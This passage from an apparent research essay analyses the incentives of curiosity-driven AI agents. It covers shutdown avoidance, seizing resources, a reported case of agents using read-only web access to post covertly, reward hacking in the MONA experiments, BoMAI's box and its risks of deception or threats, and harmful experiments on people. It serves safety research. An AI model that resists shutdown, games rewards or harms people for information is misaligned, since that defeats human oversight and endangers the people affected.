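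Telling the agent about its shutdown removes this protection. If the operators announce that they will switch it off after the next step, the agent uses that step to dissect the specimen. It would hold back if its objective also counted gains after a restart and it thought the chance of being restarted for another 100 steps was above 8%. But an agent with such an objective has a reason to interfere with the people who decide when it stops. Hiding the end protects the specimen, but an agent that faces a real chance of removal has the same reason to interfere. In the example with the 1% chance, halving the chance would be worth 10 nats to the agent.

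### Whether a short life means little harm

A single step is enough for the dissection, so an agent could do a lot of damage even with a lifespan of only a hundred steps or a short time limit. A limit on steps also doesn't determine how long the agent runs. At a thousand steps per second, a life of a million steps lasts 17 minutes, and at one step per minute it lasts nearly two years. If the limit is on time instead, a faster computer allows the agent more steps.

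The number of agents also matters. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists the ability to run many instances in parallel among the advantages that could take an AI system beyond human performance. A thousand agents with 100 steps each have as many steps in total as one agent with 100,000. But each of the thousand has its own last step, so if each also has its own specimen, they destroy a thousand specimens.

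If the agents share one specimen, each has to consider that another might dissect it first. Suppose an agent learns nothing when another does so. It then does better to wait only if the chance that another agent will act before its next step is below 10%. Above that, it can expect to lose more by waiting than the 0.1 nats it would gain. As a result, agents that might each have spared the specimen for a long time on their own may kill it immediately when they share it.

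Agents can also pass information to one another without permission. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a web-retrieval task and were supposed to have read-only internet access, but they found a way to use it to post. A post can outlast the agent that wrote it, so ending each agent after its task doesn't necessarily stop its findings from reaching the next one. The incident is evidence that such a channel can exist, but not that a curious agent would want to use it, because these agents were carrying out an assigned task.

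Delayed effects lengthen the period in which the agent can cause harm without losing information. Suppose the experiment still yields 1 nat at once, but the specimen dies only 50 steps later and the agent can study it normally until then. If the agent knows its last step is 100, it can start the experiment at step 50 without losing any later study. If it discounts future information even slightly, it has a reason to start then rather than wait. A longer delay moves the harmful action closer to the start of the agent's life.

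An agent can also leave harmful things behind without wanting a successor. If it has built a machine that collects samples, and switching the machine off would take its last step, the agent would lose 0.1 nats by switching it off. Its objective gives it no reason to clean up, so it leaves the machine running.

### BoMAI and the sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an idealized reward-seeking agent that relies on episodes for its safety. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. In each episode, BoMAI maximizes only that episode's reward. The operator can press a button to leave, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps give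 zero reward.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then, the episode's rewards can no longer change, so power over the outside world is useless to BoMAI. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter present this as an exception to the general argument that an agent with almost any goal will seek power.

To be safe, BoMAI must also believe that outside power is useless. If it came to believe that its reward was the number in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed, it might trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs about the reward fit everything BoMAI has observed.

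The design deals with this through BoMAI's prior. Each of its hypotheses is a program that predicts observations and rewards. Between episodes the program can use unlimited memory, but during an episode it has only ℓ cells, and its prior probability is proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

If β is 1/2, a program that needs ten more cells than an otherwise similar one starts with about a thousandth of the other's probability. The intended hypothesis treats the outside world as frozen during the episode, so it only has to model the room. A hypothesis in which BoMAI's actions affect the reward through the outside world also has to model that world, which should take more memory.

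The safety theorem assumes that this is true of every such hypothesis that is accurate enough. It also assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and that nothing tampers with the computer. Under these assumptions, a small enough β brings the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless hypotheses as close to 1 as the designer wants. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call such an agent "asymptotically unambitious". A separate theorem states that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the human mentor who takes over during exploratory episodes.

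The argument depends mostly on the assumption about memory. As evidence for it, the paper reports that among programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This is a reasonable first check on whether larger systems take more memory to model, though it doesn't test whether every accurate but dangerous hypothesis needs more memory than the true one.

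The theorem also doesn't cover BoMAI's early episodes. The informal argument for their safety is that BoMAI should quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. The theorem doesn't guarantee honest answers either, because a convincing wrong answer can earn as much reward as a correct one. BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. According to the paper, the operator could make such a threat empty by doing nothing about it after leaving. Nobody can build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

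The argument about outside power seems to carry over to an agent that seeks only information, if its objective counts only what it learns in the current episode, because nothing that happens outside can inform it before the episode ends. But the agent would then have no reason to propose an experiment whose results came back in a later episode, which rules out most scientific work. There is also a risk to the operator, who is in the room during the episode. An agent that wants information might learn more by frightening the operator than by answering questions, and at the end of the episode it would have no reason to preserve the operator's goodwill. BoMAI's box is meant to protect the world outside, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens to the operator.

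### Training with a short horizon

BoMAI is too demanding to run, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a related idea on real models at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its present and future rewards. MONA trains each action only on its own immediate reward, plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later:

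MONA reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The agent can still learn multi-step plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking in which one step sets up another. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state, reward and approval.

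They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in settings built to tempt the agent:

| Setting | What the agent should do | How it can cheat over several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write good tests, then code that passes them | Write correct but trivial tests, then code that passes only those |
| Loan applications | Remove the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hide the nationality in the rewritten text, then use it |
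| Grid with a camera | Score once with a block | Block the camera, then score twice |

The agent in the programming and loan settings was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each episode had two steps. The grid setting used simpler agents and allowed longer episodes. In all three settings, ordinary training led to cheating, and MONA prevented it without any extra ability to detect it. In the programming setting, the ordinary agent earned high measured rewards, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned lower measured rewards, but its code did much better on those tests. These programming results are averages over ten training runs for each method.

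The overseer must base approval on a forecast rather than on the action's observed outcome. Farquhar and colleagues found that when approval depended on actual outcomes, cheating over several steps could return even though the agent was trained on one step at a time. They also acknowledge that MONA only removes an incentive, so a model might still cheat over several steps for reasons that don't come from this training. MONA may also lose good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, so they don't recommend it for today's systems, whose potential for harm they consider limited.

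These experiments concern agents that cheat for reward, so applying their results to information-seeking agents is an inference. Training on one step at a time corresponds to a discount factor of γ = 0. An information-seeking agent with that discount dissects the specimen at once, because dissection yields 1 nat immediately and the alternative yields only 0.1. A short horizon alone therefore does not protect the specimen. The overseer's approval could, but only if the overseer foresees the loss and subtracts more than 0.9 nats from the value of the dissection. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot stop a single harmful action that earns a high reward, and the dissection takes only one step.

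## Curiosity without a limit

"Unlimited curiosity" can mean that an agent has no last step, or that its environment has no end of things to learn. Either can be true without the other. A space probe with a failing battery has a last step, but there is more sky than it could ever survey. An agent that runs forever in a room with a thousand sealed boxes will eventually have no boxes left to open.

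| | A finite amount to learn | No limit on what there is to learn |
|---|---|---|
| A known last step | The agent runs out of either time or questions | The agent always leaves something unlearned |
| No last step | The total gain is finite, so the gains fade | The total gain may be infinite |

Proposition 1 covers the top row, where the agent can add up its expected gains and choose the plan with the largest total. In the bottom row, that total may not exist.

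### Totals that never stop growing

Even a very simple world can offer an unlimited amount to learn. A coin's bias is a number with infinitely many digits, and more tosses always pin it down a little better. Sun and colleagues note that the total an agent expects to learn from T tosses of a coin of unknown bias grows like log T. For large T it is close to ½ ln T − 0.42 nats. The table compares this total, in nats, with the total from opening one sealed box per step, where each box holds a coin that is equally likely to show heads or tails:

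| Steps | A thousand sealed boxes | One coin of unknown bias | Endless sealed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.93 | 0.85 | 6.93 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 3.04 | 693 |
| 1,000,000 | 693 | 6.49 | 693,147 |
| Forever | 693 | No limit | No limit |

The total information an agent gains from tossing a coin grows so slowly that learning 100 nats would take about 10⁸⁷ tosses. But the total has no upper limit, so tossing one coin forever yields an infinite amount. Alternating between two coins forever does too, although the agent learns 5.38 nats in the first 1,000 tosses instead of 3.04. Doing nothing for a million years and then tossing forever also yields an infinite total. An agent that has no last step, doesn't discount and compares plans by their totals therefore can't rank these three plans.

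Infinite totals also remove the agent's caution. Suppose a lever will destroy the agent with probability 99%. If the agent survives, it can toss coins forever, so its expected total is still infinite, and pulling the lever looks as good as leaving it alone. But by the earlier formula for such levers, an agent with a finite life and only one coin to study refuses even a 1% risk of destruction once it has more than about 170,000 tosses left. A designer could use a different rule, such as preferring whichever plan is ahead at every step after some point, but Proposition 1 doesn't cover agents that follow such a rule.

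When the amount to learn is finite, so is the total information gain, but an agent that doesn't discount future gains has no reason to hurry. It gains the same 693 nats whether it opens the thousand boxes now or after a million idle steps. It would also spend a million steps on preparations that raised the total by a thousandth of a nat.

### What discounting repairs

A discount factor γ below 1, which also has an interpretation as a random lifespan, gives delay a cost. Sun and colleagues prove that this makes the totals finite in a world with a finite number of states and actions, where the agent learns fixed transition probabilities by counting. Let *g* be the most that the agent now expects to learn from any single action in any state. As the agent looks further ahead, the value of each action approaches a definite limit, and a look-ahead of τ steps misses at most

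*g* γ^τ / (1 − γ)

The proof works because the agent can't expect to learn more from repeating an action than from trying it the first time. So no future step has an expected gain above *g*, and the discounted total is at most *g*/(1 − γ). Sun and colleagues also prove that no policy does better than one that follows these limiting values.

For the coin, *g* is 0.193 nats, so with a γ of 0.99 the total can't exceed 19.3 nats. The actual total is about 1.7 nats, because the gains fall with every toss. The agent can now rank its plans, and a plan that waits a million years before tossing is worth almost nothing.

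An agent with an unlimited lifespan can still have a limited planning horizon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) rely on this in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* to prove that Inq, the reward-seeking agent that explores for information, is optimal. They tentatively suspect that no agent with a growing horizon could achieve the same result in every computable environment, because its horizon might grow faster than its knowledge of long-term effects.

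### Slot machines that outgrow any discount

Discounting fails if the available gains grow fast enough. Sun and colleagues show this with an infinite row of slot machines. Machine number *n* has *n* possible outcomes, and the agent starts with a count of 1/*n* for each. For large *n*, the agent expects to gain about ln *n* − 1 nats from the first pull of that machine. At step *t*, the first e^(e^(t²)) machines are available, so the best first pull has an expected gain of about e^(t²) nats.

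Even a γ of 0.01, which gives each step a hundredth of the weight of the one before, can't keep up:

| Step | Machines available | Gain from the best machine, in nats | The same, discounted to step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | About 5 × 10²³ | 54 | 0.54 |
| 3 | About 10³⁵¹⁹ | 8,100 | 0.81 |
| 4 | About 10^(3.9 million) | 8.9 million | 8.9 |
| 5 | About 10^(31 billion) | 72 billion | 720 |

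The discounted gain falls at first but then rises without end. The same happens for every γ above zero, because the discount shrinks by a constant factor at each step while the gains grow by an increasing factor.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the curiosity value makes sense only if the environment's total information content, or the speed at which it grows, has a limit. They offer this as an intuition from the example and don't prove it in general. They show that the discounted values converge if the expected gain per step has an upper limit. The values also converge if the gain grows slowly enough relative to the discounting. If the best gain starts at 1 nat and grows by 5% per step, a discount factor γ of 0.9 gives a total of 18.2 nats, but a γ of 0.96 gives an infinite total.

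The row of slot machines is far from realistic. An observation with N possible values can't convey more than ln N nats on average, so by the third step an agent would need sensors that could distinguish 10³⁵¹⁹ outcomes. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* assumes a finite set of possible observations, which keeps the discounted total below ln N/(1 − γ) for any γ below 1, however much there is to learn about the world.

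Without such a limit on observations, the problem can arise even if the row of slot machines does not exist. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of one in a trillion to the hypothesis that the row lies behind some distant door. A trillionth of an infinite value is infinite, so any plan with some chance of reaching the door has infinite value. The designer would therefore have to exclude worlds containing these machines from the agent's hypotheses.

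### When there is only a finite amount to learn

An agent can't expect to learn more than it doesn't already know. Write *w*(ν) for the prior probability of an environment ν. The expected gains over any number of steps add up to an average of ln[posterior/prior], where both probabilities are those of the true environment. Since the posterior can't exceed 1,

total expected gain ≤ Σ *w*(ν) ln[ 1 / *w*(ν) ]

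The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior. If this entropy is finite, the total is finite even without discounting, so the expected gains must approach zero.

Cohen and colleagues use this bound to prove that Inq's exploration probability tends to zero. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) applies the same bound to an agent that lets a human mentor take over when it explores, and shows that the expected sum of its squared exploration probabilities is finite.

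The bound limits how often large gains can occur, but not when. An agent with a prior entropy of 693 nats can expect at most about 69,300 steps on which the expected gain exceeds 0.01 nats, but these could be spread over a billion years. The bound also applies to an average over the worlds the agent considers possible. If the agent initially gave the true world a probability of one in a thousand, the proof allows the total in that world to be a thousand times larger.

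Whether a prior has finite entropy depends on how much probability it gives to its less likely hypotheses:

| Prior | Entropy |
|---|---|
| A million hypotheses | At most 13.8 nats |
| An endless list, each hypothesis half as likely as the one before | 1.39 nats |
| An endless list, with the *n*th hypothesis (from *n* = 2) proportional to 1/(*n* ln² *n*) | Infinite |
| A uniform prior over a coin's bias | Infinite |
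| Solomonoff's universal prior, with weights 2^(−K) | Infinite |
| The modified universal prior, with weights 2^(−K(1+ε)) and ε above 0 | Finite |

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) notes that entropy is typically infinite when the possible environments form a continuous range, as with the coin's bias.

Solomonoff's universal prior favors simple explanations by halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (2008) proves that such a prior over strings of symbols has infinite entropy. In a forum post, *Infinite entropy of universal prior and its implications for our universe*, Leuenberger (2025) cites a textbook exercise with the same result and speculates that it may explain why nature is so full of surprises. But the result describes a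 prior, which can't show how much the real world contains.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the infinity by adding a small number ε to the exponent, and credit Orseau and colleagues with the proof that this works. The entropy depends on the average program length, which is infinite under the original weights. The modified weights multiply each term by 2^(−εK), and K · 2^(−εK) can't exceed a fixed number (about 53 if ε is 0.01). Since the original weights have a finite sum, the average length becomes finite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives designers the same choice between a finite-entropy prior and discounting.

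If an agent's prior entropy is infinite, its total information gain is no longer guaranteed to be finite, but the gains may still fade, as they do for the coin. Even a finite limit may be too high to matter. If each of an agent's hypotheses takes a gigabyte of data to specify, its prior entropy could be as high as 5.5 billion nats. Learning this much at one nat per second would take 176 years.

### Whether the agent ever stops

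Inq explores less as the expected information gain shrinks, because it can collect reward instead. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, Inq was set to have a probability of 0.001 of starting a one-step exploration with an expected gain of 0.001 nats. Otherwise it would usually go on collecting reward. A pure information-seeker has no reward to collect, so it keeps pursuing smaller gains.

Human curiosity often ends with an answer. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) lists "cessation when satisfied" among the properties of specific curiosity, the desire to know one particular thing. Someone reading a murder mystery to find out who the killer is can put the novel down after finding out. An information-seeking agent would go on to the next question, even if its answer were worth far less.

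The agent has no reason to act only when it expects to learn exactly nothing from any action. It then has no preference between harmless and harmful actions, so its behavior depends on how the designer breaks ties. But an agent with a rich set of hypotheses may never reach this point. Suppose it has opened all thousand boxes but gives a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the coin in a particular box has since turned over. It expects to gain about 0.000015 nats of information by looking again. If it expects no other action to teach it more, it looks again, even if the only way to look is to break the box.

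Late in its life, the agent's behavior may depend mostly on hypotheses that it considers very unlikely and that its designers may never have thought of. In a real system, errors in the estimated gains could also be larger than the gains, so the agent might choose actions because of those errors. Both points are inferences from the objective, and neither appears as a theorem in the work of Sun and colleagues or Cohen and colleagues.

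### Watching a world that changes

Sun and colleagues' planner keeps returning to old places even in a world that never changes, as long as every state stays reachable. Old observations go out of date in a changing environment, but whether this gives the agent another reason to return depends on how its hypotheses describe the changes.

Suppose the coin in a box has a 1% chance of turning over at each step while the lid is closed. The agent has looked once, so it knows how the coin lay at that time. Its hypotheses might treat the times at which the coin turns over as fixed but unknown facts, like the contents of unopened boxes. A second look then becomes more valuable the longer the agent waits:

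| Steps since the last look | Expected gain from looking again |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 nats |
| 10 | 0.306 nats |
| 100 | 0.684 nats |

An agent with ten such boxes gains 0.306 nats per step by checking them in turn, but only 0.056 by watching a single box. If one box changes faster than another, the agent should check it more often. For example, suppose there are two boxes and the coin in the faster one has a 10% chance of turning over at each step. An agent that always makes the most informative next observation checks the faster box on eleven steps out of twelve and the slower one on the twelfth. Under these hypotheses, regular monitoring follows from the mathematics.

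All the agent's hypotheses might instead give the coin a 1% chance of turning over at each step. A second look would then have no value to the agent. It wouldn't know which side was up, but its objective counts only uncertainty about how the box works, and it has none. If it didn't know the probability, it would return often enough to estimate it, learning less and less over time. An operator who expected a curious agent to keep watch over a reservoir could find that it stopped watching once it understood how the water level varied.

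An agent that considers every computable environment has some hypotheses that list the changes in advance and others that treat them as chance. If the changes follow no pattern, a program that lists them must get longer as the list grows, while a program that treats them as chance can stay short. The evidence and the prior therefore tend to favor chance in the long run. The finite-entropy argument leads to a similar conclusion. An endless series of independent, unknown changes has infinite entropy, so an agent with a finite-entropy prior can't expect to keep learning from them at a constant rate, and its gains from monitoring must also fade.

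In some environments, an agent never encounters the same situation twice. Cohen and colleagues give the examples of a chatbot, whose conversation with a person never returns to an earlier state, and a program that proves mathematical theorems. Methods that learn by counting visits to each state are of little use there. The agent has to learn from similar situations instead, and it may never run out of new ones.

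The mathematics also implies that an agent will move to the richest source of information, as in the example of the two rooms, if it knows about the source and has a horizon long enough to make the journey worthwhile.

### Making new things to study

An agent that has learned most of what it can from its surroundings might create something new to study. Suppose it can spend 20 steps breeding a new variety of plant, and expects to learn 12 nats in total over those steps. As the agent's other options yield less information, this project becomes more attractive, and it is worth doing once they all yield less than 0.6 nats per step.

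Complexity alone has no value to an ideal information-seeking agent. The agent gains information only by learning which environment it is in, and its prior already covers everything it could build there. It would learn nothing from a machine that produces noise, or from a complicated machine that works exactly as all its hypotheses predict. Breeding a new plant would teach it something only if its hypotheses disagreed about how the plant would turn out. Creating new things therefore can't raise the agent's total expected information gain above the entropy of its prior.

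A real agent can't foresee every consequence of what it already knows, so it could learn from a puzzle of its own making. If it is rewarded for compression progress, it may be able to earn reward by creating patterns that are hard but possible for it to learn. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) argues that an agent aware of its limitations may be most curious about what would happen if it removed some of them. On this view, an agent that seeks learning progress should improve whichever ability most limits its future learning, perhaps by acquiring better sensors or more computing power. This is a conceptual argument, not a theorem, and it applies more naturally to agents with limited abilities than to the ideal agent of Sun and colleagues.

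### The curse of curiosity

Lu and colleagues use the phrase "curse of curiosity" for the danger that an agent will spend its whole life collecting irrelevant information. To identify its environment completely, an agent has to acquire as many bits of information as the entropy of its prior. An agent whose prior covers only 1,024 arcade games needs at most 10 bits. An agent controlling a robot that could be working in any physical setting needs far more than it could collect.

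The noisy TV is the main illustration of the curse, but an information-seeking agent can suffer from it without any noise. Suppose the agent is on a beach with a million pebbles, each equally likely to be black or white inside. Breaking one open takes one step and yields 0.693 nats. The agent could instead spend 20 steps on an experiment that reveals the cause of a disease and yields 5 nats, or 0.25 nats per step. If the agent knows that its last step will come before it could finish the pebbles, it never does the experiment. If it has no last step and discounts future information, it breaks every pebble first and starts the experiment a million steps later. With infinitely many pebbles, it would never do the experiment, however long it lived.

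The facts about the pebbles are true and permanent, so the agent has made no mistake by its own standards. They are irrelevant only to someone who wants something else from it. Lu and colleagues quote Howard's 1966 remark that losing everything in the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable. The curse can make the agent more or less safe. An agent occupied with pebbles isn't doing anything more dangerous, but it would be just as ready to break open a million things that people valued.

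Lu and colleagues study agents that need information to collect reward. They propose giving the agent a learning target, something it can learn with a modest number of bits and that still allows it to perform well. A target can limit the agent to a finite total of information, even if the environment contains an infinite amount to learn. An agent that wants to know a coin's exact bias can keep learning forever, but one that wants to know only whether heads is more likely than tails can expect to gain at most 0.693 nats in all. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) points out that someone has to supply the target before the agent begins to interact with its environment, so the designer must decide in advance what is worth learning.

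## Whether the search for information would harm people

An information-seeking agent would harm people whenever harm happened to be the most informative option, as with the poisoned lake. The argument that this would happen in practice, and on a large scale, has four premises:

1. The agent's objective values nothing but its own knowledge.
2. Some highly informative actions hurt people.
3. More resources, access and operating time allow more learning, so the agent has a reason to seek them.
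4. Intact humanity is not the most informative use of the matter and energy that people need.

According to the argument, people might suffer as subjects of the agent's experiments, or they might lose what they live on because the agent would learn more by using it for something else. Nobody has proved either conclusion as a theorem about information-seeking agents, so the argument's strength depends largely on how well each premise withstands objections.

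### An objective that counts only knowledge

An information-seeking agent's objective neither rewards nor penalizes harming people. The agent would choose an experiment that blinded a bystander over a harmless one if the first would teach it 2.001 nats and the second 2.

The objective counts only the agent's own knowledge, so the agent also differs from a scientist who wants to publish. It would have no reason to tell anyone about a cure it discovered, and it would warn a town about a coming flood only if it expected to learn more by doing so.

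Learning about ethics would not change an information-seeking agent's objective. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that superintelligent agents in general would need far less than a perfect capacity for moral learning to conclude that removing themselves is better than disempowering humanity. This may be true of agents whose goals change with what they learn. An information-seeking agent can find out exactly what people value and how much they suffer, and these facts will improve its predictions, but nothing in its objective makes it act on them.

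Thorstad also points out that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks language models show some of the same restraint. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone alive with tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task. Still, Thorstad's objection limits where the argument applies, since a system that weighs suffering against knowledge isn't an information-seeking agent.

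Developers might also try to build an information-seeking agent and end up with one that has a different goal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that rewarding an AI for actions that look curious doesn't determine which goal it acquires. The AI might explore ruins in Guatemala and send probes to Neptune's moons because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could be certain of every fact about an empty one.

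An agent that maximizes information gain wouldn't burn an unopened box just to be certain of what it contains afterwards, because it would never find out which way up the coin inside had been. Alexander's example shows that a slightly different definition of curiosity could be much more dangerous, but it therefore doesn't count against information-seeking itself.

### Experiments that hurt people

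Thorstad quotes a well-known example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced tumors in every living person, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds. The system's goal is a cure, but it does the harm while gathering information. An information-seeking agent wouldn't need a request for a cure to run such tests, since it doesn't know which compounds work, and a discount factor would give it a reason to hurry.

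An information-seeking agent could often learn the same things harmlessly, from records, from volunteers or by watching. If it can already predict a test's result from records, running the test would teach it nothing. But it can't answer some questions just by watching. Suppose rumors circulated about every failed bank before it failed. The rumors may have caused the failures, or people may have started them because the banks were already in trouble. If both hypotheses fit the records equally well, the agent could read records forever without learning which is true. It could find out by spreading false rumors about sound banks and seeing whether they fail.

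Suppose a sound bank has a 10% chance of failing anyway, and a 40% chance after a false rumor if rumors cause failures. An agent that starts out 50% sure that rumors cause failures expects to gain only 0.063 nats from spreading one in a single town, because the bank could fail or survive either way. After fifty towns, it would usually be more than 99% sure of the answer. Unpredictable responses therefore lead the agent to harm more people, because it has to repeat the experiment. But it can expect to gain at most 0.693 nats from the whole question, so it soon has little reason to continue. Diminishing returns limit the harm the agent does to answer any one question, but not the number of questions it investigates.

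The same reasoning applies to a scenario Alexander imagines in Astral Codex Ten, in which an AI makes half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer as a control group. If the agent wants to know the average effect of suffering on some measurement, doubling the size of both groups gains it about 0.35 nats. Going from 10,000 people in each group to four billion would gain it only about 6.4 nats. The agent would stop at a small sample if it had better experiments to run, but would otherwise keep enlarging the groups.

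An agent that relies on people's help to gather information also has a reason to treat them well, or at least to hide its harmful experiments. People answer questions, run laboratories and repair sensors, and they would probably stop helping an agent that was hurting them. They might also switch it off. The agent has less reason to treat people well as it becomes able to manage without them.

The large number of people also removes a reason for the agent to spare any one of them. An agent that dissected the only living specimen of an animal might be unable to learn anything more about that animal. With eight billion similar specimens, it would lose almost nothing by dissecting one, because it could learn the same things from the rest. If people aren't similar, the agent loses more by killing one, but it may also learn more from the dissection.

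### The power-seeking theorems

Many researchers believe that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into theorems. They consider worlds with a finite number of states, in which each state brings the agent a certain reward. Their measure of power is how well the agent could do from a state *s*, averaged over many possible reward functions:

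POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V\*(*s*) − R(*s*) ]

Here R(*s*) is the reward in *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from *s*. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can only stay in a single state, as after a shutdown, has a power of 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3. With *n* states to choose from, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1), so each extra option adds less power than the one before.

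The theorems compare a reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose going left and going right lead to separate parts of the world, and going right gives the agent all the options that going left would, apart from a relabeling of the states, and possibly more. Then going right is optimal under at least as many rearrangements as going left, for every reward function and every discount factor.

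A related theorem concerns agents that maximize only their average reward in the long run. Suppose such an agent could settle in any of ten states, including shutdown, each with a different reward. If the rewards are rearranged among the states in every possible way, shutdown has the highest reward in only a tenth of the arrangements, so the agent avoids it in the rest. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with *Pac-Man*. A player who dies can reach only one final screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of states. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

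The theorems don't show that power-seeking agents harm people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when or why such agents would take power from others.

The theorems are also hard to apply to curiosity. An optimal agent in this framework acts as if it already knew how its world works, which would leave it nothing to learn. The reward for a state also stays the same on every visit, while the information gained from visiting it shrinks. A theorist could fix this by including the agent's beliefs in the state. But most rearrangements of the rewards would then favor something other than learning, so a result about most of them would reveal little about an information-seeking agent.

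This gap hardly matters for shutdown, because an information-seeking agent has its own reason to avoid being shut down while it still has anything to learn. As some evidence from practice, Turner and colleagues mention the curious agents that Burda and colleagues trained on Atari games, which avoided death in the game because this helped them both satisfy their curiosity and complete the game.

The theorems also suggest that the agent would show some caution. Turner and colleagues consider a robot in a room with a vase. Optimal agents tend not to break the vase immediately, because doing so would reduce their options. An information-seeking agent would have a similar reason to wait if it could first learn more from the intact vase.

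### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often confuse: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents pursue it, and that many agents pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but he thinks the theorems support only weaker ones. Turner and colleagues define power so that an agent gains it whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

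Thorstad also doubts that counting rearrangements predicts behavior. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a person who would rather rob her. But his upbringing didn't assign the numbers at random, so the swap doesn't show that he only narrowly avoided becoming that person. Listing more crimes he could have committed would increase the number of rearrangements that favor crime, but it wouldn't change this.

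One of Thorstad's objections replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. The agent can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. By the same counting argument, most rearrangements would send the agent to Dreamland. If agents would go there, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, counting states is weak evidence about shutdown too.

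An information-seeking agent would avoid Dreamland, because counting sheep teaches it nothing. Several of Thorstad's other objections are also weaker against this agent, because they rely on agents having other values that hold them back and on training that steers them towards decent values. By assumption, the information-seeking agent has neither. But his point about degree still applies, since the usefulness of resources doesn't determine how much the agent would take or what risks it would run.

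Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he thinks the claim may not help us predict much, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing what the agent wants. He expects it to be more helpful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. We know what an information-seeking agent wants, so we can work out directly how useful power would be to it.

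### How much power is worth to an information-seeker

Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left. It could spend the first 100 seizing a second laboratory, learning nothing in the meantime, and then work twice as fast for the other 900. If the attempt fails, its operators shut it down before it has learned anything. The benefit depends on what there is to study:

| What the agent studies | Total without the laboratory | Total with it | Highest risk of failure it would accept |
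|---|---|---|---|
| One coin of unknown bias | 3.04 nats | 3.33 nats | 9% |
| Endless sealed boxes | 693 nats | 1,248 nats | 44% |

In both cases the agent would take the laboratory if it could do so safely. But doubling the number of tosses of the same coin adds only 0.35 nats to what it learns, while doubling the number of boxes doubles what it learns. So there is little reason to fear that an agent that has nearly exhausted its subject would harm people to learn more, but an agent in a world with much left to learn has a strong reason to expand.

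The agent could ask for a second laboratory, or trade its discoveries for one, instead of taking resources from people. Trade may even be the better plan while people are strong enough to punish theft. But the agent prefers trade only as long as it is the most efficient way to get more information, and it has less reason to keep trading with a weaker partner.

The *Artificial Agency Program*, a 2026 working draft, takes a similar view of resources. It says that curiosity "creates pressure for capability expansion", which can include delegating more or coordinating better with people and tools. It hypothesizes that an agent able to improve its own sensors and means of action will spend resources on doing so until the benefits no longer justify it. The draft also describes what would count against this hypothesis, such as an agent that never spends resources on better sensors despite a clear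 benefit.

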